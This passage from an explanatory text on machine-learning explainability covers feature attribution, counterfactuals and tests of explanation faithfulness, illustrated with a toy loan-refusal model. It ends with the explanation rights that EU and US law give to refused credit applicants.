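- If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall (consistency).

The theorem gives one correct way to divide the credit once someone has defined v(C). It does not determine how to define v(C), which includes choosing the baseline.

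Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant with a typical indebted customer, who has high debt, a long job tenure, no missed payments and a score of 30. Debt now gets 0, because the two people don't differ in it. The missed payment gets 30 and tenure 10, which add up to the gap of 40 between their scores. Integrated gradients gives the same result from this baseline. So changing the comparison from someone with no problems to a typical indebted customer changes the main reason for the refusal from debt to the missed payment, even though the model is the same and both calculations are correct.

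Lundberg and Lee's own base value is the model's average output. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, that average would be 32.5, and the scores would be about 21 for debt, 11 for the missed payment and 5 for tenure. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find that methods throughout this family depend on hidden choices in the same way, and conclude that none is free of assumptions.

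### Leaving an input out

Most models cannot process an application with the debt left blank, so an analyst has to fill in the missing facts to find v(C). Lundberg and Lee define v(C) as the average output for people who share the facts that are present. That average is hard to estimate, so in practice they often fill each gap with values from other people in the data, treating the inputs as independent.

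The two ways of filling gaps agree only when the inputs are independent. If every customer with high debt also had a low income, and nobody else did, knowing someone's income would be as informative as knowing their debt. Averaging over similar people would then give income as much credit as debt, even though the loan formula doesn't use income. Filling the gaps independently would correctly give income no credit. But with a real model, it would mean testing combinations that never occur, such as high debt with a high income, and the model's training may not have prepared it to give sensible outputs for them.

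An analyst who wants to know what the formula computes has good reason to fill in missing values independently of the known ones. An analyst who wants to know what a fact reveals about a customer's likely score may prefer to average over similar people. Readers can't tell from a list of scores alone which method the analyst chose.

### Faster versions of SHAP

Because the combinations of inputs multiply so quickly, Sarpong and Commey put exact calculation generally out of reach beyond about 20 inputs, and an image has thousands. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, tests a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, much as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. A combination with k of the n inputs present gets the weight

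(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) × k × (n − k) ]

and Lundberg and Lee proved that, when the analyst includes every combination, the fit returns the Shapley values exactly. The formula gives infinite weight to the combinations with no inputs and with all of them, so the fit must match the model at both ends. In the loan model the other six combinations all get a weight of 1/3, and the result is 10 + 35D + 10S + 15M.

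The slopes are the same as in the equally weighted fit, but the sum now gives the correct 70 for the refused applicant. The slopes match because no term in the loan formula involves more than two facts. If some points depended on all three at once, Shapley's method would give each fact a third of them, and the equally weighted fit would give each a quarter.

Kernel SHAP needs only black-box access. Other versions of SHAP are designed for particular kinds of model and use the model's internals to save time. TreeSHAP follows the branches of a set of decision trees and computes exact values without listing every combination of inputs. It has two forms that treat missing inputs differently and give different scores when inputs are correlated. Deep SHAP passes scores backwards through the layers of a neural network. It is much faster than sampling, but for most networks it gives only an approximation.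 For a linear model, each input's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

### Counterfactuals

An applicant who learns that debt contributed 35 points still doesn't know what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her directly. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him it would have offered the loan if his income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, with everything else held constant. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that help people act on a decision, and argued that such explanations don't require anyone to understand the model.

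The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find it, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and search for an input c that minimises

λ × (f(c) − y)² + d(x, c)

where x is the real input, y is the output the person wants, and d measures the distance between x and c. The first part penalises a c that misses the desired output, and the second penalises a c that is far from the person's real situation. The search repeats with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y. Wachter and colleagues restart it from several random points and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative explanations.

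For the refused applicant, an analyst can simply try each single change:

- Without the high debt she would score 20, and the bank would approve the loan.
- Without the missed payment she would score 40, and the bank would approve it.
- With a long job tenure she would score 60, and the bank would still refuse.

Two counterfactuals each require one change. To choose between them, the bank must decide which change is smaller, and it may pick one she can't make. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering what a person can change.

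They also showed how much the results depend on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grade average, entrance exam score and race, using data known to produce predictions biased against Black students. They then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. When the distance was the sum of squared changes, the search raised the grade average to an unrealistic 5.3 and barely changed the exam score, because grade averages span a much narrower range and even large changes to them added little to the distance. After the researchers adjusted for the spread of each input, the search raised the grade average only to 3.4 and the exam score to 33.4.

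Both answers also changed the student's race to white, which shows that the network's prediction for that student depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores race, because a counterfactual describes only some of what the output depends on. Similarly, telling the loan applicant to clear her debt doesn't show her that her job tenure added 10 points to her score.

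As a starting point, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, which are easier to explain. The method does not suit the loan model's yes-or-no inputs, because their median absolute deviation is normally zero and the formula would divide by it.

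The box in the paper's title is "closed" to the person who receives the explanation. The search uses gradients, so running it efficiently on a neural network requires white-box access. An outsider can look for counterfactuals by trial and error, as in the loan example, but this gets slow when there are many inputs. On images, the same technique can find changes too slight for a person to see that make a network misclassify a photograph. Such a picture counts as a counterfactual but explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a changed input must be realistic as well as close to the original.

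### One refusal, several correct answers

Choosing one of these methods also means choosing which question to answer, and most of the methods give different figures for the loan formula.

| Question about the refused applicant | Method | Debt | Missed payment | Short tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is her score to a slight change in each fact? | Gradient | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| How does her score divide, compared with someone who has no problems? | Integrated gradients or Shapley values | 35 | 15 | 10 |
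| How does it divide, compared with a typical indebted customer? | Integrated gradients or Shapley values | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| What does each fact add on average, over all eight kinds of applicant? | Equally weighted linear fit | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| What would she score without this one fact? | Counterfactual | 20 (approved) | 40 (approved) | 60 (refused) |

Each figure is correct for one question but can be wrong for another. Measured against someone with no problems, the missed payment accounts for 15 points. Subtracting 15 from her score of 70 gives 55, which would still mean a refusal, but without the missed payment her score would be 40. The difference arises because the Shapley value splits the combined 30 points equally between the debt and the missed payment, while removing either one removes all 30.

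The input units matter as much as the baseline. The bank could treat debt and missed payments as a single unit called "credit history". With someone who has no problems as the baseline, credit history would get 50 points and tenure 10. This explanation is simpler and the points still add up to 60, but the applicant could no longer tell that clearing her debt would be enough.

All these choices come before anyone outside the bank sees a result, and they let the bank choose the true answer that suits it. To avoid discussing how heavily it penalises debt, it can compare her with other indebted customers. Debt then drops out of the explanation, even though every figure is true. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers who publish attributions also report the assumptions behind them.

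### Use on language models

Researchers now apply the same methods to language models, which generate a response to a prompt. Researchers who have a model's weights can use integrated gradients. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that replaces the numerical code for each word with zeros. The zeros don't correspond to any real word, but they work well mathematically. People who can only send prompts to a company's model must use methods that remove parts of the prompt.

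To compute Shapley values for a text response, a method must first turn the response into a number. TokenSHAP estimates a Shapley value for each token (a word or part of one) by deleting tokens and measuring how similar the new response is to the original. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that programmers don't think one token at a time. Their tool, FeatureSHAP, scores larger units, such as the description of a task or one of its requirements. A score near zero can mean that the model ignored a requirement or that it would have met the requirement without being told, and the programmer has to read the code to find out which.

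*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the units themselves. In the paper's example, a model correctly declines to recommend a steak tartare restaurant to a customer who won't eat raw meat. CafGa removes parts of the prompt, requests ten responses to each shortened version because the answers vary, and uses the share of "no" answers as the output for Kernel SHAP. When the units were whole sentences, the explanation scored 0.77 on a measure of how well its ranking predicts the effect of removing or adding text. A user then split the key sentences into phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the score rose to 0.96.

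In a small study, four people who work with AI compared explanations that users had divided up by hand with those from two automatic methods, and preferred the hand-made ones 64% of the time. This approach can require over 20,000 requests to explain one answer, because the standard settings allow more than 2,000 shortened prompts with ten responses each. CafGa's interactive version stops sampling early so that users don't have to wait, which makes the estimate rougher.

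## From 2018: testing whether the extracted reasons are true of the model

An attribution method returns scores for any model, even one that has learned nothing. True and false scores look alike, so an analyst can't tell from the scores alone that the extraction has failed. In 2018 two teams at Google Brain, an AI research group, devised experiments that could expose at least some bad attributions. One team scrambled the model, and the other removed parts of the data.

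### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so if replacing the weights with random numbers hardly changes the map, the map cannot have depended on that learning. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages, beginning at the output end. After each stage they compared the new map with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing.

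The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer of the network to highlight regions of the picture. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it moves back through the network, failed the test because it gave almost the same map however many weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed. The maps from both failed methods are sharp and look convincing, and they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using any trained model.

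Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map for one photograph, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. But when the researchers included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

The input picture remains visible in the explanation because integrated gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. Suppose a loan applicant has high debt but no problem with job tenure or missed payments, and the baseline is someone with none of these problems. Integrated gradients will give zero to job tenure and missed payments whatever formula the bank uses. Debt would stand out even if the bank replaced its formula with random numbers, because only debt differs from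 the baseline.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so a network could only memorise them. The trained network got over 95% of the training pictures right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake this network's integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones.

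Passing these tests proves little, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong things. Failing them is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It used pictures made to contain two objects and trained separate networks to identify one or the other, so a good map would have to highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version.

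Researchers still use the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied weight randomisation to a new image classifier. The classifier's maps changed a great deal, which the paper took to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support so strong a conclusion, because it rules out only one way for a map to be false.

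### Removing the evidence and training again

One way to test an attribution is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how much worse the model does, but this can mislead. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed why in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, an image network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network that they trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

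Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets, and the researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. After training, they measure the new network's accuracy. Removing the most useful pixels lowers accuracy, so lower accuracy means a better attribution. They trained five networks for each condition and included a random ranking and an edge detector as controls, neither of which uses the model.

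The figures below give accuracy after the top 90% of pixels are removed. Birdsnap is a set of bird photographs, and Food 101 is a set of pictures of dishes.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradients | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
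| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |

At this level, all three standard methods did worse than random deletion. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of a picture, generally did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging them (last row) made the results much better.

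Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A scattered pixel usually has neighbours that carry much the same information, so the retrained network loses little when it is removed. Later work found that this gives smooth maps an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that blurring the maps from its own method improved their ROAR results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD. The order of the methods in the table may therefore partly reflect how coarse their maps are.

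*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on a set of small photographs and found that integrated gradients performed poorly there too, although the method satisfies its theoretical conditions.

A retrained network is also a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier example, high debt and low income always go together. If a tester deletes debt from the records and trains a new loan model, the new model can use income instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then make debt look unimportant, even though the bank's model uses debt and ignores income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every input carrying the same information is removed, which is partly why they test several levels of removal.

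### When the explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked what happens when an analyst runs two explanation methods on one prediction and gets conflicting answers. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. The data scientists expected the numbers to differ, and 24 thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They counted methods as disagreeing when the top features were different, their order was different, or the same feature had opposite signs.

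Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Rank agreement counts only the features that are in the same position in both lists. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Of the other three measures, one compares signs, one compares both signs and positions, and one calculates the correlation between the whole rankings.

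For the refused loan applicant, the gradients were 50 for debt, 30 for the missed payment and 10 for tenure. The Shapley values measured against a typical indebted customer were 0, 30 and 10. With k = 2, the two lists have only the missed payment in common, so feature agreement is 1/2. Rank agreement is 0, because the missed payment comes second in one list and first in the other. Pairwise rank agreement is 1/3, because only one of the three pairs, the missed payment and tenure, is in the same order in both explanations. Both explanations are correct, so low agreement does not prove that either is false.

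The researchers applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

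Random sampling error probably explains little of this disagreement, because the team ran the sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference. The number of top features compared, k, does affect the results. COMPAS has only seven features and the comparison used the top five, so any two explanations shared at least three, and feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

To see how people choose between explanations, the team showed five pairs to each of 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies. Participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When explanations disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time. In 33% of cases they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In another 32%,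 they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition.

Choosing an explanation by intuition favors one that seems plausible, but if a model relies on race, the faithful explanation may be the one that looks wrong. One participant avoided this mistake, remarking that an explanation giving weight only to age and race could be a sign of bias in the data.

Fourteen participants said they had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, but that is only 12 people.

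*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Analysts would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and all be wrong. A deployer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead.

### Why an attribution can leave the question open

Some failures remain even when an analyst computes the scores perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near one case. For example, a borrower might want to know whether repaying part of her debt would lower her risk score.

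Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the gap between the model's output and the baseline. Linearity, in their sense, means that when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

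The theorem also assumes that the input in question varies over a continuous range around the case and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the user. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and differently elsewhere, as reasonably complex neural networks can. The loan formula has only yes-or-no inputs and doesn't meet these conditions, so the example needs a model whose inputs include the amount a person owes.

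Suppose an applicant owes £20,000 and the baseline is someone who owes nothing. At one bank, the risk score rises steadily from 10 at no debt to 70 at £20,000. At another, it rises from 10 to 80 at £15,000, then falls steadily to 70 at £20,000. Debt is the only input, so any complete method must attribute the full 60-point difference to it at both banks. If the applicant repays £1,000, her score drops to 67 at the first bank but climbs to 72 at the second, so she can't tell from the 60 points whether repaying would lower or raise her score.

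The proof generalises this construction. It keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and bends the curve further away until the attribution takes any value one likes. Linearity lets the argument carry over to models with more inputs. Two models can then behave in opposite ways near the case and have identical attributions, so for any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

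Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out when the model doesn't. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. Guessing by coin flip gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A theorem about the worst-case model might not matter for the models people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to an input at all, and which direction of change in the input would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but nobody could have predicted when. On images, no method did much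 better than chance.

These results do not make Shapley values false. They still divide the gap from the baseline correctly, and for a linear model they also show how the output responds to each input. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend putting the question to the model directly, by changing the input many times and recording the outputs. If outputs can't change faster than a known rate L, the probability of detecting that one input matters is

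sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where n is the number of queries, δ is the range of the changes to the input, and ε is the smallest change in output that counts. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five queries give about 92%. The cost grows quickly when several inputs may matter jointly, and for ten pixels it takes roughly 20,000 queries to pass 90%. This approach needs only black-box access, so an outsider could use it if the bank allowed that many queries.

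Later theorems suggest the problem is broader. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that scoring groups of features can avoid this. But grouping loses detail, as the "credit history" unit did in the loan example.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose again that high debt and low income always go together. One training run might produce a model that relies on debt, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on income. A faithful ranking would change from one model to the next, so a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of them. The bank could avoid both problems only by leaving the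 two features unranked. The researchers had a computer check their proof, which guards against errors of logic but can't show how often real data meet its assumption.

### Measuring faithfulness

The main measures of faithfulness ask different things of an explanation:

- Deletion measures remove the inputs with the highest scores and record how much the output or the model's accuracy changes.
- Stability measures check whether similar inputs get similar explanations.
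- Ground-truth measures apply a method to a model whose workings the tester already knows, and compare the result with those workings.

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose an analyst gives every loan applicant the same scores: 35 for debt, 15 for a missed payment and 10 for short tenure. These scores are perfectly stable, but they are wrong for someone with low debt, whose missed payment adds nothing. A second analyst reports how much each applicant's score would fall without each fact. The missed payment gets 30 points for the refused applicant and 0 for an otherwise identical person with low debt. Every figure is correct and would do well on a deletion test, but a stability measure would penalise the difference between two similar people, even though the model does treat them that differently.

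A tester who compares an explanation with a known ground truth must still decide what that truth is. In the loan formula, debt could count for 20, 35 or 50 points, depending on how the tester divides the 30 points it shares with the missed payment. Each choice favours a different method. Krishna and colleagues add that in most real applications nobody knows the ground truth, which is why people want an explanation.

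Researchers also measure fidelity, meaning how closely a simple stand-in for the model reproduces its outputs. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights. Stefanowski warns that high fidelity doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The two-condition rule extracted from the loan model matched every decision but still left out job tenure.

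Stefanowski recommends using several measures together. He also cites a review of 381 XAI papers, only 5% of which explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in depth. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) object that measuring fidelity and stability gives little evidence of whether an explanation helps anyone do their job. That is a question for tests of the later steps.

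### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, argued that when the stakes are high, developers should give up post-hoc explanation and build models that people can read. The case is compelling for decisions about credit, bail or medical treatment. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model everywhere could be used in its place. If the match is imperfect, some people will get false reasons for decisions that change their lives, and none of the tests above can certify that a particular applicant's explanation is true. With a readable model, nobody has to extract the reasons. A regulator can enter the refused applicant's three facts into the loan formula, get 70, and check every sentence of the bank's letter against the formula. On this view, a bank that prefers an opaque model should have to show what the public gains from it.

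Krishna and colleagues' figures for data in tables show little sign that readable models predict less accurately, which is the usual reply, made out of concern that more people would suffer wrong decisions. On COMPAS, logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve, was right 84% of the time, the same as the neural network. On a German credit dataset it was right 74% of the time, against 70% for the network and 75% for a random forest. Krishna and colleagues still say that complex models often achieve higher accuracy. Jesus and colleagues state that simpler models generally have "much lower predictive accuracy", though they did not test this. They name credit scoring as one of the few fields where people regard complexity as a real limitation.

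That evidence has limits. The German test set had 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people. The COMPAS models learned to predict the risk category that another algorithm had assigned, which may be easier than predicting whether someone will reoffend. Both datasets also consist of a small number of meaningful columns, unlike photographs or text. Still, a lender with records like these has reason to measure the supposed loss of accuracy before choosing an opaque model.

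Another reply is that readable models are readable mainly to experts, as Langer and colleagues warned. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photographs. Overall they preferred ProtoPNet, a network that bases its classifications on learned examples and so has its explanation built in. Respondents with experience of XAI favoured it more strongly, while those without preferred ACE, a post-hoc method. The survey measured preferences, so it is weak evidence about how well people understood the explanations.

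This reply weakens Rudin's position less than it may seem to. An applicant who can't read a formula can ask someone who can to determine whether the bank's letter is true. But the applicant still needs the bank to disclose the formula and to send a letter she can understand.

The argument is weakest for large language models, because nobody has built a readable model that can do the same tasks. Researchers therefore still have to test extracted explanations. They now ask whether the reasoning a model writes out is faithful and whether the concepts they find in its activations are real.

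## From 2018: explanations the law requires

In the European Union and the United States, the law gives applicants who are refused credit a claim to some explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone could extract reasons from a trained model.

### The dispute over "meaningful information"

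Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. They can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least where a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them.

For years lawyers disagreed about whether this phrase created a right to have an individual decision explained. Supporters could point to recital 71 of the GDPR, under which a person should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". But recitals set out the reasons for an EU law and do not create rights on their own. Article 22(3), which is binding, lets a person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but does not mention explanation. Sceptics could therefore argue that a general description of the system was enough. On this reading, the bank could tell the refused applicant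 that it looks at debt, job tenure and missed payments, without telling her how these had counted in her case.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

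The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. CK already had a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", and the company objected that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the score and statement were not enough. The company still provided nothing more, the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

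The second court found clear signs that the information was false as well as insufficient. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit standing, although the refusal was based on profiling that rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value of each factor in her case, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to release scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

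### What the explanation must contain

In February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned mainly that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. It also compared translations of the word "meaningful" in the regulation, which suggest that the information should be useful (Dutch), relevant (Romanian), or both intelligible and of some value (German). The court treated these meanings as complementary.

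A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The company must meet these requirements even if its system is complex. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the result behind the refusal, and why that result differed from the one it sent to CK.

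The CJEU held that providing only a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

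Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see, but cannot deny her all information.

The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself, but the CJEU's answer includes no such requirement. A supervisory authority can demand whatever information it needs from a company, but somebody first has to suspect that the explanation is false. CK had an unusually strong clue, because a very good score contradicted the refusal. The applicant in the loan example would have no such clue if the bank sent her a coherent but false explanation.

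### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is strongest when no person takes part in the decision. If a loan officer reviews every application, the bank can argue that it does not decide solely by automated means. The CJEU narrowed this argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A bank whose officers sometimes overrule the score could still dispute whether they draw strongly on it.

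Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers more of these mixed decisions. It applies when a deployer, such as the bank, makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

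Its starting date is not entirely clear. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, including credit.

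The delay applies only to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it and the right is formally in force.

A bank could still object that the rule classifying credit systems as high-risk is in the delayed part, so there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems in Annex III, and that legislators could have added Article 86 to the timetable if they had wanted to delay it. The wording favours the applicant, but the bank has an arguable case until a court rules.

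The right may also be hard to use in the meantime, because a person who does not know that the bank used an AI system is unlikely to ask what role it played. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for deployers' separate duty to inform people under Article 26(11). The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates, because the AI Act does not affect the GDPR.

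### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out what lenders must do to comply. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Unlike the GDPR right, this duty applies whether a machine or a person made the decision.

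The regulation and its official comments, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, require the lender to give the principal reasons. It cannot just report that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the comments, more than four are unlikely to help.

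The CFPB also publishes sample notices in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One is a checklist with entries such as "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender may not tick the closest entry if that entry differs from the factor the lender used. The bank in the loan example could not tick the entry about obligations and income, because its model uses debt but not income. It would have to add "amount of debt" to the form.

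In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they still had to give specific reasons for their decisions even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a second circular, it warned against relying on the sample checklists when they did not fit. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

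Regulation B's official comments are not on that list, and they contain no exception for complex models. A lender that cannot identify its reasons therefore still cannot comply, although there is no longer a circular stating this explicitly. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

### Which list could the bank send?

In the loan example, debt was the first reason listed with one baseline, but with another the missed payment came first and debt was not on the list.

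Under the comments to Regulation B, a lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and pick the factors on which she falls furthest short of the group's average. It may also use any method with substantially similar results. In the loan model, the approved applicants nearest the cut-off score 40. They have high debt and a short job tenure but no missed payment. The table adds both groups to the two earlier baselines and shows Shapley values, calculated on the assumption that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

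| Comparison group | Debt | Missed payment | Short tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no problems | 35 | 15 | 10 |
| A typical indebted customer | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All applicants | 21 | 11 | 5 |

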